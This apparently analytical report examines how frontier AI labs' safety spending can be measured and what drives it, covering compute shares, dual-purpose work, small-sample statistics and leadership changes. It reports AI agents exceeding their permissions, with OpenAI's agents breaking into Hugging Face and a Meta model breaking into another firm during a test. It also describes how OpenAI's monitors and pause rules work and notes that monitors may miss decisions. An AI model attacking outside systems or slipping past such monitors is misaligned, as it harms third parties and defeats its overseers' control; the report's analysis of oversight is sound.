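Anthropic can see its own computing records, so its estimate avoids the guesswork of the other two methods. It published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

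The total excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development took between half and three quarters of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research used between 3% and 4.5% of all its compute. The filters that check customers' requests would add to that share if they count as safety.

News reports of the announcement disagreed about what a second figure, 12%, measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gave it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. If that is right, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of half would account for all of the 6% that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of research compute, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says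 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". That is a narrower activity than the one Anthropic measured, and the percentages are shares of a larger total.

A single week is also a small sample. If safety used 6 of 100 units of compute and the lab then started a training run that used another 100, safety's share would fall to 3% even though the safety teams had lost no compute. Pausing other work has the opposite effect. In August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first, while many other jobs stayed on hold. That would have raised safety's share of the compute in use even if the safety teams ran no more experiments than before.

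Safety's share of a lab's spending is probably closer to its share of compute than to its share of staff, because labs spend so much on compute. If a lab spends five times as much on compute as on pay, and safety gets 4% of the compute and 10% of the payroll, then safety gets 5% of the combined spending.

Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An inspector can establish how many hours a chip ran, but has to judge whether it ran a safety experiment. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one, which should help, but the public may not see the same evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research,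 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An auditor's report on capital spending also relies on private records, but the auditor applies published rules.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI announced its monitoring cost after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that small detectors inspect a model's internal activity every time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot rule out a real violation within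 half an hour.

The monitoring system covers evaluations and trial-and-error training that use tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and says the figure varies a lot between jobs.

The share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much of its work the monitors cover. If they cover 30 of every 100 units of compute, they add 6 units (20% of 30), and monitoring takes 5.7% of the new total of 106. If they cover only 5 units, monitoring takes about 1%. OpenAI has not published the coverage in a form that lets outsiders work out the actual share. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to a safety team in 2023.

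### Safety work that pays for itself

Dual-purpose safety work reduces harm and also makes the product better or easier to sell. A lab would do much of it even if everyone there thought a catastrophe was impossible.

Training from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want, but it also turned out to be very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT.

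Reliability matters more as models work for longer without supervision, since an agent that takes actions nobody asked for is both a hazard and a bad product. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described suspending its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's alignment, adding monitoring and giving users more control. All of that is safety work, but OpenAI could hardly have used or sold the model without it.

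Misuse filters block requests for help with things like building a weapon or breaking into a computer. They protect the lab from lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, but they also refuse some legitimate requests, which loses the lab some sales. A lab that cared only about profit would still install filters, but it would probably make them less strict than a lab whose leader feared a catastrophe would. The strictness of a filter may therefore be better evidence of the leader's beliefs than the amount spent on it.

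Labs have similarly mixed motives for spending on security. Stopping thieves from copying a model protects the public from misuse and protects the lab's most valuable property. Isolating a model so that it cannot attack other companies helps the lab less directly. OpenAI says that its new security requirements came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It may have accepted these out of concern about the danger, but its agents had just broken into another firm, so it also had strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent a repeat.

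Monitoring also has commercial value. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, but it can still benefit because companies are more likely to let an agent into their systems if someone is watching it.

A simple rule shows when revenue is enough. Let $c$ be the cost of a project, $\pi$ the extra profit the lab expects from it before subtracting that cost, and $b$ the amount the leader would pay for the reduction in catastrophic risk. The leader approves the project if

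$$\pi + b > c$$

Suppose a monitoring system costs $20 million and the lab expects it to bring in $30 million from cautious customers. The leader approves it even if they place no value on reducing risk ($b = 0$). If an interpretability project has the same cost but an expected return of $2 million, the leader approves it only if they value the reduction in risk at more than $18 million. If the expected return is $15 million, a mild concern worth a little over $5 million is enough.

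Fear of catastrophe therefore makes the clearest difference to work that customers won't pay for. It can also increase spending on dual-purpose work, but that effect is hard to see. For example, a lab might spend 10% of its budget on dual-purpose work and nothing on safety-only work for commercial reasons alone. If a worried leader adds two percentage points to each, an observer would notice safety-only spending rise from nothing to 2%. But a large new contract with a bank could easily cause the same rise in dual-purpose spending, from 10% to 12%.

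### Testing whether safety can be separated from capability

One way to draw the line is to ask whether a safety metric improves by itself as models get more capable. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tried this in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title means presenting capability progress as safety progress.

For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. If the two rankings are nearly identical, a lab can improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

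Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, correlated strongly with models' general capability. Scores on others, including some tests of bias, did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to be more dangerous. Ren and colleagues proposed reserving the term "safety research" for goals that are empirically separable from general capability progress.

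The test applies to benchmarks, so a forecaster can't use it to classify a budget. A strong correlation between safety and capability scores does not prove that safety work achieved nothing, because the labs with the most capable models may also have spent the most on making them safe. The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, most of which could do far less on their own than today's agents.

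Since then, labs have begun to measure what their agents do. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its research and engineering agents made. This rate is more directly related to the danger than a test of moral knowledge is, but it is also hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss decisions they should block.

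*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict separation between safety and capabilities compute. Labs would log every computing job and classify as "capabilities" any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Most training from human feedback would presumably count as capabilities. The rule is meant to verify an agreement to slow down, and a lab that could exempt research by calling it safety would be tempted to do so.

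The example disclosure shows how one set of accounts can produce several figures for safety's share of compute. The imaginary lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 21% for serving customers, and 7% is idle. If all the other research is about safety, it takes 4% of all compute and 5.9% of research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety too raises the share of all compute to 8%.

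Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capability work and that many cases are borderline. They propose that an outside auditor check each disclosure and that the lab describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it counted as non-capability work. Eventually they would like the figures to appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries liability. That would hold reports of safety spending to a standard closer to the one for factory investment, though auditors would still have to judge what each project was for.

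They estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if labs tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the measurement is accurate enough to verify their example of a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, but too imprecise to compare labs that spend 4% and 7% on safety.

### Two labs, two rankings

The definition of safety spending can reverse the apparent relationship between leaders' beliefs and what their labs spend. Suppose Lab A's leader puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and the lab spends 4% of its budget on safety-only work and 12% on dual-purpose work. Lab B's leader puts the probability at 25%, and the lab spends 7% and 5%. Lab B spends more on safety if only safety-only work counts, but Lab A spends more, 16% to 12%, if dual-purpose work is included.

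| Part of dual-purpose work counted as safety | Lab A (leader says 5%) | Lab B (leader says 25%) | Larger safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7% | Lab B |
| A quarter | 7% | 8.25% | Lab B |
| Half | 10% | 9.5% | Lab A |
| All | 16% | 12% | Lab A |

The lab with the more worried leader spends more on safety under the narrow count, which excludes dual-purpose work, but less under the broad count, which includes all of it. The ranking reverses once more than three sevenths (about 43%) of dual-purpose work is counted. Two researchers who agree on how the labs spent their money could therefore still disagree about whether worry raises safety spending.

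Lab A might have more customers that demand reliable and secure products. If that demand explains its 12%, a researcher who used the broad count would wrongly conclude that its leader's calm outlook had led to more safety work.

Lab A could also overtake Lab B on the narrow count by relabelling. If it reclassified a third of its dual-purpose work as safety-only, its narrow share would double to 8%, above Lab B's 7%, without any change in the work itself. A lab has more reason to do this once journalists or regulators start watching the number.

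### Why the broad count still matters

Dual-purpose work can still protect the public when it makes money. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into another company works equally well whether the lab bought it out of fear or to win a contract. The narrow count is better for testing whether leaders' beliefs affect spending, but it is a poor measure of how well the public is protected because it leaves out most of a lab's security, monitoring and misuse filters.

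Neither way of counting safety spending measures how much it reduces risk. A safety-only project can fail, and a cheap security fix may prevent a disaster. Some dual-purpose work may increase risk. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, and the revenue helps pay for more capable models.

If someone who thought catastrophe impossible took over Lab B, the 7% it spends on safety-only work would be at risk, but most of the 5% it spends on dual-purpose work would probably survive because customers would still want it.

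## How much can a handful of labs show?

Even if researchers had honest answers from every leader and audited figures for safety resources, they would have very few labs to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which it lists as SpaceXAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, lists six members on its *Membership* page. The forum includes Amazon and Microsoft but not xAI, so only four companies appear on both lists.

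Wider definitions of an AI lab include companies that don't build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, adding Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to Epoch's five. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those twenty include IBM and Samsung, and Samsung's published framework covers AI that runs on devices.

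Analysts disagree even about which few labs count as frontier labs. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", as quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. But by Epoch AI's central estimate, DeepMind had more computing capacity than any lab except OpenAI at the end of 2025.

### The arithmetic of six labs

A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no such relationship. To test whether labs with more worried leaders devote a larger share of their resources to safety, a researcher would calculate $r$ across labs, then calculate how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong. By convention, the result is statistically significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

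The usual test converts the correlation into a quantity called $t$, which grows with both $r$ and the number of labs $n$:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With six labs, $t$ must exceed 2.78 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.81. Randomly matching six safety shares to six leaders would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty.

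Whether a study passes the threshold also depends on chance, because the correlation in a small group can differ a lot from the true one. The last column of the table gives the true correlation at which a study would have an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Number of labs | Correlation the study must find | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
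| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Corporate research gives little reason to expect correlations like these. In the survey of finance chiefs, expected earnings growth and recent asset growth together accounted for about 5% of the variation in individual firms' investment growth, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05). A true correlation of 0.2 between catastrophe belief and safety share is therefore a reasonable figure to test, although nobody has measured it.

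The number of firms needed to detect a true correlation $r$ is approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 0.84 raises the share of studies that reach significance from half to 80%. The function in the denominator rescales the correlation, turning 0.2 into 0.203, so that estimates follow roughly a bell curve around the true value. Dividing the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which is 2.80, by 0.203 gives 13.8. Squaring that gives about 191, and adding 3 gives 194 firms.

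With six labs and a true correlation of 0.2, a study would find a significant correlation only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no relation. Any significant correlation it found would be at least four times as strong as the true one, and about one in six would have the wrong sign.

A single unusual lab can also create the whole correlation. Suppose the leaders of five labs put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and their labs assign 4%, 3%, 6%, 3% and 4% of staff to safety. The correlation is zero. If we add a sixth lab whose leader says 30% and which assigns 12% of its staff to safety, the correlation rises to 0.91, well past the threshold. Anthropic could easily be such a lab, since its founders left OpenAI over safety. The correlation would then mostly reflect how Anthropic differs from the other labs, whatever the reason for the difference.

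### Ranking labs and predicting their shares

A forecaster might settle for a humbler question: of two leaders, does the more worried one run the lab with the larger safety share? If both quantities follow bell curves, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

If the correlation between executives' beliefs and their labs' safety allocations is 0.2, a forecaster who uses those beliefs to predict which of two labs allocates more to safety will be right about 56% of the time, 6.4 percentage points better than chance. Six labs make fifteen pairs, so the forecaster would expect to order about 8.5 of them correctly, compared with 7.5 by chance.

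Beliefs help even less in predicting the share itself. Using them multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.98 when $r$ is 0.2. If labs' safety shares typically lie four percentage points from the average, a forecaster who uses beliefs instead of guessing the average will reduce the typical error from 4 points to 3.92.

| True correlation | More worried leader has the larger safety share | Reduction in typical prediction error |
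|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% |

These figures overstate how well a forecaster could do, because they assume the forecaster already knows the true correlation. If six labs showed a correlation of 0.2, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.73 to 0.87. The forecaster could not tell whether to expect a lab with a more worried leader to devote a larger or smaller share of its resources to safety.

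### Why more years of data do not solve this

Research on chief executives gets much of its statistical power from following firms over time. Quigley and Hambrick note that such studies typically span 15 to 20 years. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023, but waiting another decade for more data would help less than it seems.

Ten annual figures from one lab are not ten independent facts, because each year's budget starts from the last one. If the figures for any two years have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ figures carry as much information about the lab's typical share as

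$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten years count as 1.22. Six labs followed for ten years would supply 60 figures but only as much information as about 7.3 labs observed once. An endless series would bring the total to 7.5. Extra years average out the accidents of a particular budget, but they do nothing about the lasting differences between labs.

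Most labs have also had only one leader, so researchers can't separate the leader's effect from the lab's. If Anthropic's safety share stayed five points above the average every year under Amodei, a researcher could attribute all five points to him, all five to the company, or some to each, and every version would fit the data equally well. The Swedish study left out single-leader firms, and the firms it kept had about four chief executives each over twelve years, according to Quigley and colleagues.

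More years of data would help if a leader's belief changed while the lab otherwise stayed the same. Researchers could then compare the lab with itself, much as researchers have compared companies whose finance chiefs grew more or less optimistic from one quarter to the next. But a lab leader's belief is likely to change because of a new model, an accident or a rival's progress, and any of these could also change the budget in ways that don't depend on the leader's belief. The same news also reaches the other leaders, so there may be no unaffected lab to compare with.

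### The handover at Google DeepMind

A change of leader can help separate the leader's influence from the lab's, and one of the five labs has recently had one. On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. The other four labs' companies still have the same chief executives, apart from Altman's few days out of office in 2023.

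In principle, a researcher could measure both men's beliefs, record the share of the lab's staff working on safety before and after the handover, and compare the change with changes at other labs. Subtracting the average change at the other labs would remove the effect of news that reached everyone. Suppose the share fell from 6% to 4% at Google DeepMind while rising by an average of one percentage point at the other four labs. The handover would then be associated with a drop of three points relative to the other labs.

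The small number of labs limits this comparison too. Even if Google DeepMind's share fell more than any other lab's, chance alone would produce that result one time in five.

The handover also has no clear date. Martin Peers wrote in The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* that Kavukcuoglu had in effect already been running the lab day to day. He had become Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. In a memo that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu had been responsible for the Gemini models "for a while". A researcher who took August 2026 as the start of the new leadership might therefore attribute a year of Kavukcuoglu's decisions to Hassabis.

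Much else was changing at Google at the same time. Chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found a company, Nolan reported, and Google had lost Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Its next flagship model was months late. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over a Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pressure to catch up or the departure of safety-minded staff could reduce safety's share under any leader. Losing capability researchers would raise safety's share of staff even if nobody joined the safety teams.

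Hassabis's beliefs were also among his reasons for changing jobs. He wrote in his memo that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. *Agency Costs in Small Firms* (Bianchi and Luomaranta, 2021) avoids this problem by using changes of chief executive in Finland that followed a health shock to the executive's spouse, which is unlikely to reflect what the executive thinks about the firm's future.

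If Google DeepMind's safety share stays the same under Kavukcuoglu, that won't prove leaders' beliefs are irrelevant. He may worry about catastrophe as much as Hassabis does, since they have worked together for over 13 years and Hassabis praised him for championing the lab's mission. Pichai may decide the budget, or Hassabis may still influence it as chair. A sudden change would be more informative, particularly if Kavukcuoglu moved staff within weeks and cited risk as a reason.

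### Labs that share people, money and accidents

The arithmetic so far treats each lab as a separate case, but three of Epoch's five are connected through OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI, and Anthropic's founders used to work there. Similar views about AI at these labs may come from the same early conversations.

Money and equipment also connect the labs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in 2026, Transformer reported. If Amazon ran short of chips, Anthropic and OpenAI might both have to cut back at the same time.

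Even accidents at different labs can share a cause. In 2026 a Meta model broke into another company during a security test. According to Transformer, this reportedly happened because an outside evaluator, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly. A spokesperson told The Information that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem. If both labs then tightened their security, a researcher who treated them as two independent cases would be wrong, because both were responding to the same mistake.

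The formula for repeated years also works for labs. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much labs raise safety spending on average after a scare, and any two labs' responses have a correlation of 0.3. Six labs then count as

$$\frac{6}{1+5\times 0.3} = 2.4$$

independent ones. Twenty labs would count as 3.0, and no number of labs could count as more than 3.3.

Shared influences distort comparisons between labs less. A scare that raises every lab's safety share by two percentage points doesn't change the gaps between labs, so it can't create or hide a relation between those gaps and leaders' beliefs. Comparisons become less reliable when labs fall into groups whose members resemble each other. Suppose six labs form three pairs, and within each pair there is a correlation of 0.6 between the leaders' beliefs and also between the other influences on safety spending. The variance of the estimated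 relation then rises by a factor of $1 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1.36$, so the six labs provide about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. With four independent labs, a correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant.

Labs also copy and respond to one another. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. The four labs may have judged the risk separately, or one may have retreated first and the other three responded. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses.

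Competition for staff can instead make labs' safety staffing diverge. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety, and 20 safety researchers move from the first to the second. Safety's share of staff falls to 8.2% at the first and rises to 11.8% at the second, a gap of 3.6 percentage points, even though neither leader's beliefs have changed.

### What close study of a few labs can establish

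Statistical tests compare outcomes across cases, but a researcher can also investigate how a single outcome came about. If a lab set its safety budget in March and its leader first became worried in June, the worry did not cause the budget. Two reliable dates are enough to rule out that explanation, regardless of how many labs there are.

One decision can also refute a claim about what leaders always do. If even one leader who fears extinction has taken staff away from safety to catch up with a rival, then it is false that such leaders never do this. The same case would not refute the weaker claim that they tend to protect safety staff, because a tendency allows for exceptions.

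Good documents can make one explanation more likely without proving it. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff, and an investigator thinks the two possible reasons, the leader's growing fear and a large customer's demand, are equally likely. The investigator then finds a private memo, written before the customer appeared, in which the leader asks for the increase because of a frightening test result. If such a memo would turn up 60% of the time when fear was the reason and 5% of the time when the customer was, finding it raises the odds in favour of fear from even to 12 to 1, which is a rise in probability from 50% to 92%.

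By comparison, suppose the investigator finds that, of two labs, the one with the more worried leader has the larger safety share. This happens 56% of the time if the true correlation is 0.2 and 50% of the time if it is zero, so it favours a correlation of 0.2 over none by a factor of 1.13. It would take about 21 independent pairs in a row with this result to match the memo's factor of twelve. Six labs give only fifteen pairs, which aren't independent because they share labs. But the 60% and 5% used for the memo are the investigator's own judgments, and somebody who thought leaders often write such memos for show would choose figures closer together.

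Close study also suits the question because the labs under study are nearly all the labs that matter. A medical trial with five patients is weak evidence about millions of others, but someone forecasting safety spending at the frontier mostly wants to know about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI themselves. A correlation of 0.6 this year between their leaders' beliefs and the share of resources each lab gives to safety would be a fact about the whole group. A forecaster would still need to know whether it was a coincidence, and whether it would survive a change of leader or the arrival of a new lab. The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in 2024 and nine in 2026, so the group itself changes quickly.

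Epoch keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Leading AI companies* page. A researcher could use it to check whether either lab began advertising for more safety staff before or after an accident, a new commitment or a leader's change of tone. The archived postings are dated and the labs can't change them later, but they don't show who was hired or how much compute the new staff received.

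Close study of a few labs has its own bias toward decisions that leave good records. Dismissals, lawsuits and break-ins produce investigations, leaked messages and sworn testimony, but the ordinary budget meetings that divide most of a lab's staff and compute for the year seldom do.

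## What has moved safety resources inside the labs?

Four decisions between 2023 and 2026 left a public record. OpenAI promised compute to a safety team in 2023, and in 2026 it paused training after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic delayed training a model and moved staff to safety work. Meta held back a model even though Mark Zuckerberg doubted that the industry needed to slow down.

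In the pure form of the belief account, the share of its resources a lab gives to safety depends only on how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is. That share would then change only after the leader's belief changed, and a leader who thinks the danger is small would give up nothing for safety. But incidents, staff, investors, rivals and regulation could also change how much a lab gives to safety, and several may act at once.

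### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

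The events just before the announcement fit the belief account. Altman had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier. Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had also become alarmed by about that time. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that experiments in mid-2023 convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. They spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people. But a company gives up nothing on the day it makes a pledge, and the pledge helps it recruit worried researchers, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

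The wording could also be interpreted in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table shows what this could mean if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled the amount every year.

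| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the two cheaper readings, OpenAI could have kept its promise without ever giving the team more than 5% of its compute.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to giving it the compute it had been promised. OpenAI reset compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between resets, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned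 its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

The evidence only partly fits the idea that fear of superintelligence set the budget. If it had, the team should have had plenty of compute at first and lost it only as the fear faded. Altman's public tone did soften in late 2023, and five sources said access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss him that November. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and none of them described an early period when it was plentiful.

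Sutskever's loss of influence explains the later decline better. He had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over compute. Sutskever may have been as worried about superintelligence in 2024 as in 2023, but he was no longer in a position to secure compute for the team.

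Competition probably mattered as well. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes similar pressure two years later on teams that didn't work on safety. Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI, under pressure from Google and Anthropic, had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers working on other things were often refused compute, and the image and video teams felt neglected. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. If the employees are right, the Superalignment team may have lost out because its work was far from the main product, rather than because anyone had changed their mind about the danger.

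The end of the team does not show that OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its total resources to safety. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones. They may have thought other safety work was more useful. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI did not comment, so the public account comes mostly from one side.

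### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

In April 2026 the New Yorker published Altman's explanation for the departure of many of OpenAI's safety researchers. He said his "vibes" did not really suit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That summer OpenAI gave up weeks of training for safety, which a forecaster who used his remark to predict the budget would not have expected.

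A forecaster who knew how OpenAI's executives were treating warnings from staff would not have predicted it either. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

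OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described these changes as a shift of resources towards safety.

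Employees raised the problem of monitoring before the breach without result, but OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring afterwards. The comparison is unusually clean because the company, its chief executive and the subject of the complaint were the same. If the employees' account of the emails is accurate, this suggests that the breach was the main cause of the spending.

OpenAI gave a second reason on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach, but it slowed work on the model because an existing policy, its Preparedness Framework, required better safeguards at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A test result was enough to trigger this rule, so no leader had to become more worried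 that week for OpenAI to act.

Altman's beliefs may have changed too. In late July he called the breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. By September he was saying that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). This order of events is consistent with Altman moving the resources because the breach frightened him. But a chief executive who was not frightened would also have had to stop the company's agents from attacking other companies, if only because of the lawsuits. A survey of Altman's beliefs in June would also not have predicted the pause.

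Altman's beliefs may not have been the most important ones. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that he was not closely involved in security, and that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions. Brockman said in a Bloomberg podcast that he tries to do as little compute allocation as possible. He leaves decisions about research compute to Chen and Pachocki, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). Brockman blamed the breach itself for the slowdown and called the changes to OpenAI's processes very painful.

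Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of compute had moved to safety. If safety had 5% of all OpenAI's compute before the breach and gained five to ten percentage points, its share grew two- to threefold. If Chen was counting only research compute, and research used half of the total, safety gained 2.5 to 5 percentage points of all compute. Some of the compute that moved may have gone to the new monitoring, which OpenAI needed before it could resume training.

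### The employees' letter

Staff pressure is a rival explanation for what OpenAI did in August. In the last week of July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement. According to Transformer, they warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

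A lab has good reason to listen when so many skilled people sign a letter, since they could leave. The timing of OpenAI's two-week pause, announced on 18 August, is also consistent with the letter having had an effect. But the letter can hardly explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which came immediately after the breach. The signatories asked for government action rather than more safety staff or compute at their own companies. Some of the most senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, so the letter was only partly a message from staff to management.

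The breach had probably also brought in many of the signatures. If it caused both the letter and the pause, the two would have come close together even if the letter had no effect. The letter's effect seems to have been small at first, because Anthropic had endorsed it, yet Constantin reported on 19 August that the company saw no need to slow down.

Regulation could have had a similar effect. In Transformer's view, an executive order had by late July effectively given the US government a say over which models companies could release. By then, members of Congress were also calling for hearings on the breach. OpenAI may have slowed down partly to avoid stricter rules, but the reasons it gave were the breach and Astra.

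### What happened at OpenAI in the autumn

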